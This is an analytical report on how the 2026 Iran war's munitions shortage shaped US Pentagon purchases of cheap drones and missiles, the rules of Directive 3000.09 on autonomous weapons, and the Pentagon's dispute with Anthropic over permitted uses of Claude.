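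Whether Iran spent more on shooting down LUCAS drones than the United States spent on the drones depends on numbers that CENTCOM has not released. If Iran fires a $500,000 missile at every $55,000 drone, it spends about nine dollars for each dollar the United States spends. If only one drone in ten draws a missile, because guns shoot down some and nobody notices others, Iran spends slightly less than the United States. The cost-exchange ratio could therefore favour either side, depending on how often Iran's crews fired missiles at the drones. A drone that gets through undetected may do more damage than one that draws a missile, but it does not improve this ratio for the United States.

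Cooper's claim would also be too broad if he meant the whole war. US forces had fired 1,500 Patriots by August, which cost about $6 billion at $4 million each. To cost Iran as much, LUCAS would have to make it fire 12,000 interceptors costing $500,000 each, and a squadron formed only in December is unlikely to have had anywhere near that many drones. Cooper also had reason to present the weapon favourably, because his own command had introduced it and he was speaking to senators who help decide what the Pentagon buys. CSIS notes that complete assessments of LUCAS's performance remain undisclosed.

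It is also unclear how many of those Patriots were fired at drones. Horowitz says the United States often used its best interceptors against $50,000 Shaheds, while CSIS says the Patriots were fired at ballistic missiles. The difference matters because cheap interceptor drones such as Merops can save only the Patriots that crews would otherwise have fired at drones.

### LUCAS compared with the missiles that ran low

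The LUCAS drone can partly replace long-range missiles. It can fly 500 miles, which is farther than the guided weapons in plentiful supply but only half as far as a Tomahawk. One Tomahawk costs $3.6 million, about as much as 65 LUCAS drones at $55,000 each.

The comparison looks worse for LUCAS once it includes warhead weight. A JASSM carries a 1,000-pound warhead (about 450 kilograms). If LUCAS carried as much as a Shahed, about 50 kilograms, nine drones would deliver the same weight for $495,000, a third of the $1.5 million that officials gave for an air-launched missile of this type. That cost advantage disappears if Iran shoots down two out of three drones, or at a lower loss rate if LUCAS, which is slightly smaller than a Shahed, carries less.

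When aircraft can fly safely over the target, guided bombs are a better bargain than missiles or attack drones. A 2,000-pound bomb costs roughly one and a half times as much as a LUCAS and weighs about 18 times as much as a Shahed's warhead. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists the weapons that CSIS thinks could keep the United States fighting if key missiles ran out, and none is a drone. The list includes guided bombs and a helicopter-launched missile for ground attack, and two decades-old air-to-air missiles for use against drones and cruise missiles. In a war where the US controlled much of the sky, a shortage of expensive missiles could lead commanders to use older weapons rather than adopt new ones.

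### Did the shortage bring in LUCAS?

The 2026 shortage very probably didn't cause the Pentagon to adopt LUCAS, which was deployed in December 2025. If its 18 months of development ended with that deployment, work started around the middle of 2024. That was also before the first large drain on American interceptors, in June 2025, when US crews helped defend Israel in its 12-day war with Iran. Army Times' *Race of attrition* (2026) cites CSIS estimates that they fired 100 to 150 THAADs and about 80 SM-3s. Those losses couldn't have created a need for LUCAS anyway, because an attack drone can't intercept a ballistic missile.

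If an earlier shortage helped speed up LUCAS, the more likely one is in Tomahawks, which the Navy used heavily against the Houthis. That use began before LUCAS was developed, and Hegseth's order to speed up drone purchases came a few months after Admiral Kilby had warned Congress about Tomahawk supplies. But the reasons officials gave concern cost and imitation. CENTCOM described the task force as a way to get low-cost, effective drones to troops quickly, and an official told The War Zone that it was meant "to flip the script on Iran".

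Adoption was also not strongest where the shortage was worst. Stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors fell furthest, and Park writes that there are no good alternatives to them against ballistic missiles. LUCAS drones substitute for strike missiles, and the United States still had about two-thirds of those. Supplies have not recovered, so it is too early to tell whether interest in LUCAS would fade if they did.

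The munitions shortage has given people who already wanted cheap drones a stronger argument and a more receptive audience. In March, in the second week of the war, Horowitz and Kahn were already urging the United States to invest in these weapons. They cited cost and Ukraine's experience as well as limited supplies of interceptors, and noted that the country spent less than 0.5 percent of its defence budget on fielding such drones. By August Horowitz was describing LUCAS and similar weapons as the main way to rebuild the arsenal within two years. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026), however, argues for first working out which munitions matter most in the most likely and most dangerous wars.

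Iran's own use of drones is another test, because American and Israeli aircraft were destroying its missile launchers. By 2 March, two days after the war began, the United Arab Emirates had counted 689 drones, 174 ballistic missiles and eight cruise missiles aimed at it. Drones were already 79 percent of the total, so Iran had planned to fight mainly with drones before it lost most of its launchers. Horowitz and Kahn reported that Iran's ballistic missile launches were already declining in the second week, and they expected it to rely more on Shaheds as a result.

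## What the Pentagon ordered before and after the Iran war

The Pentagon already wanted LUCAS and other cheap weapons before the Iran war. Its main drone programmes date from 2023 and 2025, and officials drew up the 2027 budget request before the first strike, although they published it two weeks after the April ceasefire. After the war depleted its stocks of expensive missiles, the Pentagon made deals for thousands of cheaper ones, but committed several times as much money to making the expensive ones faster.

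The table lists the main steps in order. Most of the dates come from CSIS.

| Date | Step | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Replicator | Thousands of cheap autonomous systems |
| June 2025 | President Trump's executive order on drones | Small drones made in the United States |
| September 2025 | The Missile Defense Agency asks industry for ideas | An interceptor costing less than $750,000 |
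| December 2025 | Drone Dominance | About 340,000 small drones |
| 28 February 2026 | The Iran war begins | |
| April 2026 | The 2027 budget request, drawn up before the war | Missiles at every price |
| May 2026 | Agreements with makers of low-cost missiles | 10,000 ground-launched cruise missiles |
| June 2026 | The Army asks industry for ideas | Interceptors costing less than $1 million |
| June to August 2026 | Contracts with Lockheed Martin and RTX | THAADs, Patriots and Tomahawks |
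| September 2026 | Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announces an Autonomous Warfare Command | A headquarters for drone warfare |

### Drone programmes that predate the war

The Replicator Initiative was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, with the stated aim of offsetting China's advantage in numbers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also presents it as a response to lessons from Ukraine and the Middle East, but the Houthi attacks on shipping that CNAS describes began nearly three months after Replicator did.

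It is unclear how many weapons Replicator delivered. *Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations report whose authors include Michael Horowitz, credits it with opening a path for later investment but doesn't say how many drones it delivered. In July 2025, a month before the later of Replicator's two deadlines, Hegseth wrote that US units "are not outfitted with the lethal small drones the modern battlefield requires". He had little reason to praise a programme he inherited from the Biden administration, and Replicator wasn't only about small drones. Still, he would hardly have written that if thousands of them had just reached the troops.

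Hegseth's memo followed Trump's order of June 2025, which aimed to remove regulatory hurdles for drone makers. Klare (2025), in *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*, says the memo reclassified small drones as consumables, closer to ammunition than to aircraft, which makes them simpler to buy. In the passages Klare quotes, Hegseth complains that the United States has fallen behind on drones and has too few firms making them, but not that it lacks missiles. Copying what works in Ukraine and building up domestic factories were both good reasons to buy drones even with full munitions depots.

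The $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme turned the order into purchases. It holds short competitions, called gauntlets, and buys from the winners. CSIS gives its goal as 340,000 drones by the end of 2027, while Doshi and colleagues give 300,000 for $1 billion, with the unit price falling to $2,300. Either way, the average is a little over $3,200 a drone. Ukraine's army received 340,000 FPV drones about every six weeks in 2025, so the programme is small by wartime standards. In February 2026, before the Iran war, the programme's senior adviser told senators that the first gauntlet would end in early March with about $150 million in orders.

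The Air Force was also already buying cheap cruise missiles, under a programme called the Family of Affordable Mass Missiles (FAMM). Congress had authorised multiyear purchases of these missiles in 2025, according to an opinion article in the New York Post (2026), and the Air Force's enacted 2026 budget funded 1,000 of them. CSIS dates FAMM from the April 2026 budget documents, but that is only when the five-year plan appeared.

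### A budget that only looks like a response to the war

The Pentagon requested $70.5 billion for munitions in its 2027 budget. The 188 percent increase in the title of Breaking Defense's *The Pentagon wants a 188 percent bump for missile procurement* (2026) implies a figure of about $24.5 billion a year earlier. Anyone who saw the request in late April, two weeks into the ceasefire, could easily have assumed it was meant to pay for the Iran war.

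Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that officials had drawn up the budget before the Iran war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace*. Hurst had some reason to present the budget as separate from the war, because the Pentagon was considering another request for the war's costs, which the White House sent in June. But the budget's purchase plans support his account, because they run to 2031 and officials could hardly have worked them out in the seven weeks after the first strike.

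The increases are large. CSIS compares the numbers of Patriots, THAADs and Tomahawks requested across the services, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions* gives the Air Force's numbers for the other three.

| Weapon | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD interceptor | 37 | 857 | 23-fold |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | 57 | 1,049 | 18-fold |
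| Patriot interceptor | 341 | 3,203 | 9-fold |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | 423 | 1,317 | 3-fold |
| JASSM cruise missile | 381 | 821 | 2-fold |
| FAMM low-cost cruise missile | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |

The FAMM, the only cheap missile in the table, is also the only missile whose order quantity stays the same, and the Air Force's orders for cheap bomb kits fall. The FAMM programme is growing, since the Air Force plans to request more than 5,000 in 2028, but the expensive weapons took priority in the 2027 budget.

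An earlier shortage probably explains much of this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, notes in *DOD Munitions* (November 2026) that a senior Pentagon official testified in 2025 that several key munitions were in short supply. Crews fired many THAAD interceptors, which had the biggest increase, in the 12-day war of June 2025. This evidence suggests that a shortage led the Pentagon to act before 2026 by ordering more of the missile that was running out.

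The Pentagon's spending was slow to respond to munitions shortages. *Pentagon Plans Major Boost in Spending and Research on Mass-Producing Munitions*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force's missile budget fell from $6.0 billion in 2024 to $3.7 billion in 2026, with a planned rise to $11.4 billion in 2027 and $16.0 billion in 2029. Some of the drop may be a matter of bookkeeping, since a separate spending law added money at the very end of fiscal 2025.

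### Half of the weapons, a small part of the money

CSIS found that 49 percent of the guided munitions in the 2027 request cost less than $600,000 each, rising to more than 70 percent in the request planned for 2031. This is the best-known evidence that the American arsenal is becoming cheaper, but the percentages are shares of the weapons requested, and shares of spending can be very different.

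Suppose a country buys 100 munitions, 49 at $200,000 each and 51 at $4 million each. The cheap ones cost $9.8 million in total and the expensive ones $204 million, so nearly half of the weapons account for less than 5 percent of the spending. If it instead buys 70 cheap ones and 30 expensive ones, the totals are $14 million and $120 million, and the cheap weapons still account for only about a tenth of the spending.

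The Air Force's request works much like this example. A FAMM counts as cheap only if it costs less than $600,000. At just under that price, 1,000 of them would cost about $600 million, or about 5 percent of the Air Force's missile funding for 2027.

The count includes guided bombs and the kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, which the Pentagon has bought since the 1990s. In a year when it bought mostly bomb kits, the share would be well above 49 percent even if Americans fought the same way, and CSIS gives no share for earlier years. The share could also rise by 2031 partly because the surge in orders for expensive missiles ends.

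Other omissions make the shift look smaller than it is. CSIS's count comes from the missile and ammunition budgets, so it leaves out the 340,000 drones of Drone Dominance, which would far outnumber everything else in it. It also excludes agreements made after 21 April, including the one for 10,000 cruise missiles. The number of cheap guided weapons is therefore almost certainly rising fast, but the 49 percent figure is a poor measure of how fast and does not show who picks the targets.

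### Deals after the war

Starting in May 2026, the Pentagon signed a series of framework agreements for low-cost missiles. Under a framework agreement, the government tells a company how many weapons it expects to buy over several years, and the company invests its own money in factories on that basis. The agreements are not orders, since Congress still has to provide funds and the Pentagon still has to sign a contract.

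The agreements cover two main programmes. The Pentagon expects 10,000 ground-launched cruise missiles from the Low-Cost Containerized Missiles programme by the beginning of 2030, and FAMM would supply more than 27,000 air-launched ones over five years. The Navy also plans to request about 4,500 low-cost hypersonic missiles by 2031 under the Multi-Mission Affordable Capacity Effector programme. In June it paid the start-up Castelion $23.4 million for 50 pre-production missiles, or $468,000 each.

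These weapons should arrive sooner than the old ones. Anduril expects to deliver the first 1,000 of its Barracuda-500M missiles in 2027, between 7 and 19 months after the May agreement, while the Pentagon's budget documents allow 34 months from a Tomahawk contract to the first delivery. Shorter lead time is the strongest reason for a country short of munitions to buy new weapons. But Anduril's date is a forecast for a missile it has yet to make in quantity. *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) also reports experts' view that such deals won't fix the shortfall immediately.

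Over the same summer the Pentagon signed much larger contracts for established missiles. In July it raised a Patriot deal with Lockheed Martin to as much as $58.6 billion. The deal is meant to increase output from about 600 missiles a year to 2,000 by 2030, three years later than the date Horowitz and Kahn gave in March. It let Lockheed Martin start work before the two sides had settled the price and other terms, which suggests some urgency.

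The table compares the contracts with the maximum cost of the cheap programmes. That maximum assumes every low-cost missile costs $600,000, CSIS's threshold, so the true total is lower.

| Weapon | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, contract | About 2,000 a year by 2030 | Up to $58.6 billion |
| THAAD, contract | About 400 a year | Up to $35 billion |
| Tomahawk, contract | More than 1,000 a year | $22.9 billion |
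| SM-3 IIA, contract | No figure | $0.7 billion |
| FAMM, planned | 27,000 | At most $16.2 billion |
| Containerized missiles, planned | 10,000 | At most $6 billion |
| Navy hypersonic missiles, planned | 4,500 | At most $2.7 billion |
| Drone Dominance | 340,000 | $1.1 billion |

The four contracts total about $117 billion, and the cheap programmes at most $26 billion. They cover different periods, some of the Patriots will go to allies, and the Pentagon may not spend the full amount on either. But no reasonable correction for this would close the gap. The expensive missiles are also under contract, while most of the cheap ones are still only planned.

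The 2027 request divides its extra money in much the same way. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that $52.9 billion would go to the dozen munitions that the Pentagon calls most critical, more than twice the entire 2026 munitions budget of $24.5 billion. Even if the whole 2026 budget had gone to those dozen, they would still receive $28 billion of the $46 billion increase, or about 60 percent. The real share must be higher, because the 2026 budget also paid for other things. Fabey, in *Pentagon budget 2027*, reports that the Navy also wants most of its money, $14.9 billion of $22.6 billion, for priority weapons such as the SM-6, the Precision Strike Missile and the Patriot.

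The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (DoW), also wants $16.3 billion to strengthen the defence industry's factories and suppliers. The *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* puts the main emphasis on weapons and their parts. That money could also help makers of cheap missiles, who need rocket motors, batteries and chips too.

Big contracts for old weapons can have lasting effects, as Ukraine's drone factories did. Lockheed Martin has promised more than $9 billion of its own money to expand capacity, and the companies with framework agreements together raised their capital spending by 31 percent in a year. Once the factories are built, their owners and the towns around them will want the Pentagon to keep ordering. A shortage can therefore keep a military buying the weapon that ran out, and this may be the more common result in a rich country that can wait for more to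 be made.

Cheaper interceptors are the clearest exception. The Missile Defense Agency asked industry for one in September 2025, less than three months after the 12-day war ended. The Army began looking for its own in May 2026, a month after the ceasefire, and aimed for a live-fire demonstration that autumn. Lockheed Martin is also developing a Patriot that should cost less than half as much as the current one. The timing and the choice of weapon both fit a shortage well in each case, because interceptors ran down fastest. But a $750,000 interceptor is cheap only compared with a $4 million Patriot, and none of the three was ready to replace the missiles crews fired in the spring.

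Cheap weapons can run short too. CNAS (2026) wrote in March that the Army had only just begun buying Coyote interceptors and was using them faster than the factory could supply them.

### An office for drones and a planned command

After the war, on 29 June 2026, Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports to his deputy. Doshi and colleagues describe the manager's powers as broad. The office can approve programmes at each stage and direct the services to move money, and it absorbs the groups that had handled counter-drone defence and autonomous warfare. It would oversee $53.6 billion in requested funds for drones and counter-drone defences.

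That is about three-quarters as much as the request for munitions, and about 4 percent of the $1.45 trillion defence request. In March, Horowitz and Kahn had put spending on fielding cheap drones below 0.5 percent of the budget. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because the new figure covers defences against drones and may include some very expensive aircraft and ships. Still, it's by far the largest sum the Pentagon has sought for drones, and since it is part of the 2027 request, the Pentagon decided to seek it before the war.

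On 30 September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to bring the services' scattered drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 30 November officials set a timetable to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. Creating the command requires a law, but the officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one.

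Hegseth's team named the project after Agincourt, where an outnumbered English army beat armoured French knights with longbows in 1415. The comparison is about numbers and cost. The command's approved mission also includes "winning the cost exchange" and contains no reference to scarce missiles, at least in the part that Vincent quotes. The memo also directs the services to create career fields for robotics. In Ukraine, a drone branch gave officers a lasting stake in drones, and an American command could do the same even if every munitions depot were full by 2031.

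### The case for a two-year sprint

*Out of Ammo* makes the fullest argument that scarcity should push the United States towards cheap weapons. Its starting point is Taiwan, which China's leaders want to be able to take by force by 2027. The Iran war has used up many of the missiles that American plans rely on. According to a CFR summary, the report's central claim is that no amount of government spending can rebuild an arsenal of expensive missiles within two years. Cheap drones and missiles could reach useful numbers in that time, as Ukraine's did, so the report argues that the Pentagon should buy those first.

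The paper recommends buying both expensive and cheap weapons, and accepts that some of the cheap ones will fail. For LUCAS, it suggests copying the Liberty ships of the Second World War, when many American yards built simple cargo ships to the same design. It recommends that officials put delivery dates ahead of cost and quality for urgent weapons, and quotes Hegseth's view that an 85 percent solution now is better than a perfect one that never arrives.

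Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, had made a similar argument to senators on 21 April. He expected the traditional manufacturers to need one to two years to increase production and said that would not be soon enough, so the Pentagon should also press newer companies for low-cost cruise missiles and drones. His testimony is better evidence for the shortage explanation than anything officials said when they launched Replicator or Drone Dominance, because he asked for different weapons on the grounds that the usual ones would come too late.

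The argument depends heavily on the two-year deadline. A Patriot or Tomahawk ordered at the start of fiscal 2027, with a lead time of 25 to 51 months, would arrive between late 2028 and early 2031. If a war over Taiwan starts in 2027, only weapons that arrive sooner can help. If it starts in 2032 or never happens, the expensive missiles will have arrived, and the rush to buy substitutes will have cost money. Wanting the ability to invade by a certain year is also different from planning to invade that year. The sprint is therefore a response to a forecast of war as well as to depleted stockpiles, and the case for it would be weaker with only one of them.

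Some of the report's advisers had an interest in the answer. Its study group included people from Anduril and Saronic, which make drones and unmanned boats, and Kathleen Hicks, who announced Replicator when she was deputy defence secretary. The authors take sole responsibility for the report, and several study group members came from neither industry nor the programme.

### Money that stayed in the bank

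In July 2025, Congress passed a budget law that gave the Pentagon at least $7.7 billion specifically to scale up cheap weapons quickly. More than 90 percent of the law's money for such weapons was still unspent in August 2026, according to Doshi and colleagues. They partly blame a government shutdown and arguments inside the administration, and urge the Pentagon to commit all the money by the end of the year.

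By then the heavy fighting had been over for more than four months, and American commanders had been short of interceptors since the spring. The Pentagon spent less than $1 billion of the money Congress had approved for cheap weapons in 13 months, while it signed contracts worth $117 billion for established missiles in three. If a shortage of expensive missiles had made the Pentagon hurry to buy cheap weapons, it should have spent the approved money first. Contracts with start-ups do take longer to negotiate than a new deal with Lockheed Martin, but that is also a reason to expect shortages to favour established weapons.

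Much of the 2027 money may never arrive. The administration put $350 billion of its defence request into a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Defense Daily's *Army Seeks Massive $36.6 Billion Missiles Investment In FY ‘27* reports that two-thirds of the Army's missile money, $24.5 billion, depends on that bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, nearly all the money for Drone Dominance also depends on it.

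The Pentagon requested 3,203 Patriot missiles, up from 341 the year before, but 2,936 of them depend on the reconciliation bill. Without it, the Pentagon would get money for 267, a cut of about a fifth instead of the ninefold increase that many headlines reported.

In August CSIS said it was still unclear whether the bill would pass. Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, wants the money to go through ordinary spending bills, while his Democratic counterpart, Chris Coons, thinks the total is too high, according to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*. Neither objection is to the weapons themselves. Congress has been encouraging purchases of both cheap and expensive munitions. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require faster buying of low-cost munitions, according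 to The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster?*, and the House Armed Services Committee voted to allow multiyear contracts for 13 critical munitions, including Patriot and THAAD.

CNAS's *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, published in October, calls the 2027 budget necessary but insufficient to close the munitions gap, even if fully funded. Breaking Defense's analysts agree that the request far exceeds what industry can make, and expect the Pentagon to spread the spending over several years. The 3,203 Patriots requested would take more than five years to make at the 2025 rate.

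### Buying without a plan

GAO found that the Pentagon has no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to what the armed forces need, and no single office in charge of fixing the shortages. Officials told GAO that the services can end up reacting to world events instead. For example, when American gifts to Ukraine and other countries worsened a shortage of 155mm shells, the Army greatly increased shell production without basing the decision on the Pentagon's total requirement. One risk GAO sees is that the services will buy more of some munitions than they need. Pentagon officials largely accepted its recommendations, according to Lawrence (2026), in *The military lacks an 'overarching plan' to improve munition stockpiles*.

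This finding supports half of the shortage argument, that shortages affect what the United States buys, sometimes more than plans do. But in GAO's example the Army responded to a shortage of shells with more of the same weapon, as the Pentagon later did when it was short of Patriots.

Older shortages had a similar result. Foreign Policy (2024) reports that the air war over Kosovo in 1999 and the campaign against the Islamic State from 2014 nearly exhausted American stocks of key precision weapons. Neither led the Pentagon to adopt cheap autonomous weapons. The electronics for them were expensive in 1999 and only becoming cheap in 2014, so these cases suggest that a shortage does little to speed adoption until a good substitute exists.

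GAO's advice also conflicts with part of the plan for a sprint. Because the Pentagon's process for validating requirements takes years, Doshi and colleagues want officials to be able to bypass it when they buy certain cheap weapons. GAO wants purchases tied more closely to requirements. Doshi and colleagues favour a time limit on the exemption, which would reduce the conflict but not remove it. An executive whose company develops low-cost unmanned systems writes in War on the Rocks that the Pentagon has no agreed standard for what counts as "affordable mass". Without one, he argues, people will just buy more of whatever is cheaper.

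Pentagon officials are partly unsure how large the shortage is. GAO found that the Pentagon hasn't regularly checked its central munitions database against the services' records. Park (2026) judges in *Munition Inventories* that some stocks are in good shape and a few are critically short, so a general sense of crisis could easily lead the Pentagon to spend money on the wrong weapon.

### The distance to Taiwan

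Many of the cheap weapons on order lack the range to reach a war in the Pacific from the safest bases. CNAS (2024) concluded that American forces there need drones with long range and endurance, which will inevitably cost more than those used in Ukraine. A Small Wars Journal article warned in May that drones are of limited use at long range and urged the Pentagon to resist a drone-heavy strategy, though it welcomed the agreements for low-cost cruise missiles.

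Doshi and colleagues put the range of the LUCAS drone at roughly 2,000 kilometres, while CSIS gives 800. Guam, the main American base in the western Pacific, is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan, so by either figure American forces would have to launch LUCAS from a ship or from an ally's territory much closer to China. With a range of 2,000 kilometres, it may be useful in Japan or the Philippines, but a range of 800 would leave its crews within reach of far more Chinese missiles.

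Small drones would be useful only to troops already on Taiwan or nearby islands, which seriously limits Drone Dominance as an answer to the missile shortage. As Fletcher reported in November, it is long-range weapons that have become scarce, and a drone with a range of a few dozen kilometres can't replace a Tomahawk, however cheap it is. The containerized missiles and FAMM are better substitutes, but they cost perhaps a hundred times as much as the drones.

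### Cheap weapons and autonomous ones

Hardly any of these purchases require a machine to choose a target. A low-cost cruise missile that flies to coordinates a person entered is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, just like a Tomahawk. A guided bomb kit is cheaper still, and it steers the bomb to a target the crew chose. Drone Dominance pays $2,300 to $3,300 each for small drones, and unless the Pentagon requires more autonomy, pilots can fly them by hand as Ukrainians do.

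Some of the more autonomous weapons are expensive. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft is an unmanned fighter that will fly alongside piloted jets, search for enemy aircraft and air defences, and attack them on its own once the pilot authorises it. According to Klare, the Air Force planned in 2024 to buy up to 2,000 at $25 million to $30 million each, for a total of as much as $60 billion. Each would cost as much as about 10,000 of the small drones. The aircraft will count as autonomous only if the pilot lets it attack whatever hostile aircraft it finds, and a shortage of cheap munitions would not affect that decision.

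Replicator is the main exception because it sought systems that were both cheap and autonomous from the start, but it began before the Red Sea and Iran campaigns had depleted munitions stocks.

Distance could still lead the Pentagon to make its cheap weapons more autonomous. *Out of Ammo* focuses on sinking ships, which can move a long way while a slow drone is in flight. At the Shahed's cruising speed of 185 km/h, a LUCAS would need nearly 11 hours to fly 2,000 kilometres, and a ship steaming at 20 knots would cover about 400 kilometres in that time. A Tomahawk flies at about 880 km/h and would arrive in a little over two hours, when the same ship could be at most 85 kilometres away. As with the Houthis' drones, either an operator would have to correct the LUCAS's course over a radio link that China would try to jam, or the drone would have to find the ship itself. Replacing fast missiles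 with slow drones could therefore lead the Pentagon to delegate more. This is the most direct way a missile shortage could lead to autonomous weapons under the American plans, but it applies only if the Pentagon uses slow drones against moving ships. The low-cost cruise missiles it has agreed to buy in much larger numbers may be fast enough to avoid the problem.

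## The Pentagon's rule on human judgment

The Pentagon could buy slow drones that hunt for ships by themselves without changing its policy on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 permits such weapons if senior officials approve them, and it lets the deputy defence secretary waive that approval for urgent military need. A munitions shortage might count as an urgent need. But the cheap weapons that US forces turned to in 2026 probably didn't need approval, and there seems to be no public record of anyone using the waiver. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, but he did not give a munitions shortage as a reason.

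### What a weapon has to pass

Ash Carter issued the first version of the directive in 2012 as deputy defence secretary, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current one in January 2023 while in the same post. Its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", applies to every weapon the directive covers, but the text never defines "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person can meet the standard by assessing the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates on its own.

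Much therefore depends on what designers and testers do before launch. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get new instructions from the operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. Operators need controls that clearly show what they do and what the machine does. These rules apply to cheap weapons as well as expensive ones, however a service buys them.

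Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before troops receive them.

| Stage | Who approves | Some of what they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows for human judgment, limits the time and area of attacks, and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets |
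| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Tests show that it works, operators have training, engineers can reprogram it quickly, and lawyers have finished their review |

An approval covers a type of weapon, no matter how many the services buy. A modified version needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

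### Which weapons skip the senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Weapons that pick their own targets under an operator's supervision are also exempt if they attack only equipment and defend a base, ship or vehicle against a fast or very large attack. Exempt weapons still have to meet the judgment standard and pass tests.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
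| Interceptor drone whose operator picks each target | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Swarm of interceptors that divides up the Shaheds attacking a US base while an operator watches | No | Supervised defence against equipment |
| The same swarm, if the Pentagon plans to use it without a radio link | Yes | Nobody can stop it |
| LUCAS drone sent to fixed coordinates | No | Semi-autonomous |
| LUCAS drone that searches the sea for any warship of one class | Yes | Software picks the target |

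A drone that finds a ship by itself might also avoid the review. The Department of Defense counts a homing weapon as semi-autonomous if crews plan the attack so that its sensor, when it switches on, is likely to detect only the targets an operator selected. This is easier with a fast missile, because the target has less time to move. In the time a Tomahawk takes to fly 2,000 kilometres, a ship moving at 20 knots could reach any point in a circle of about 23,000 square kilometres. In the 11 hours a LUCAS would need, the circle would grow to about 500,000 square kilometres and be much more likely to contain ferries, tankers and fishing boats. An attack that is semi-autonomous with a Tomahawk could therefore be autonomous with a slow drone, even if the sensor and software were identical.

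### The waiver for urgent need

The directive lets any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need". It doesn't define that phrase or put a time limit on the waiver.

A munitions shortage could directly create such a need. Suppose American forces have fired most of their long-range missiles in a war over Taiwan, and a company offers drones that can find warships but that no senior official has reviewed. If the only alternative is to let an invasion fleet pass, an official who would have rejected the drones in peacetime might accept them. As with Ukraine's drones, the military could keep using them after the crisis ends.

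A waiver would lift the senior review but leave in place the testing rules, the human judgment standard and the services' duty to carry out legal reviews. Without the senior review, though, a service eager for the weapon would have more freedom to decide whether its own tests were good enough.

The public can't tell whether any deputy secretary has granted a waiver. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. Congressional committees may know more, because the law requires the defence secretary to report to them every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

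The Iran war was a weak test of the waiver. Interceptor stocks ran down fastest, and supervised interceptor drones that defend a base are exempt. Guided bombs and LUCAS drones that fly to fixed coordinates are also exempt, so the United States could use all of these substitutes without a waiver. A shortage would put pressure on the rule only if the best available substitute had to find its own targets.

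### The revision that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026, two months after the April ceasefire with Iran, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI. He gave Hegseth until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that.

The new version has to fit the memorandum's general policy, which could make the rules either looser or stricter. The policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading of that definition would be tougher than the present directive, since nobody can correct a drone that has lost its radio link. The definition was probably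 written with AI software in general in mind, because weapons are a small part of the memorandum.

No revised directive seems to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. On 24 July, Just Security described it as still pending, and Vincent's account of the timetable that officials set on 30 November for the Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't mention one. The 2023 text therefore can't yet be compared with a revision. Under a 2023 law, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain the reasons, so Congress may see a revision before the public does.

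### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's rules allow more than some of its suppliers do. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was one of four firms that won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. By early 2026, Claude was reportedly the department's most widely used advanced model. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to limit that use. They reportedly asked Anthropic and other companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes".

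Anthropic was reportedly willing to relax its policies but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but that today's most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk, bar defence contractors from working with it and phase out its products within six months. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on 9 March. One judge blocked them on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court refused to suspend them, which according to the Congressional Research Service undid the first ruling.

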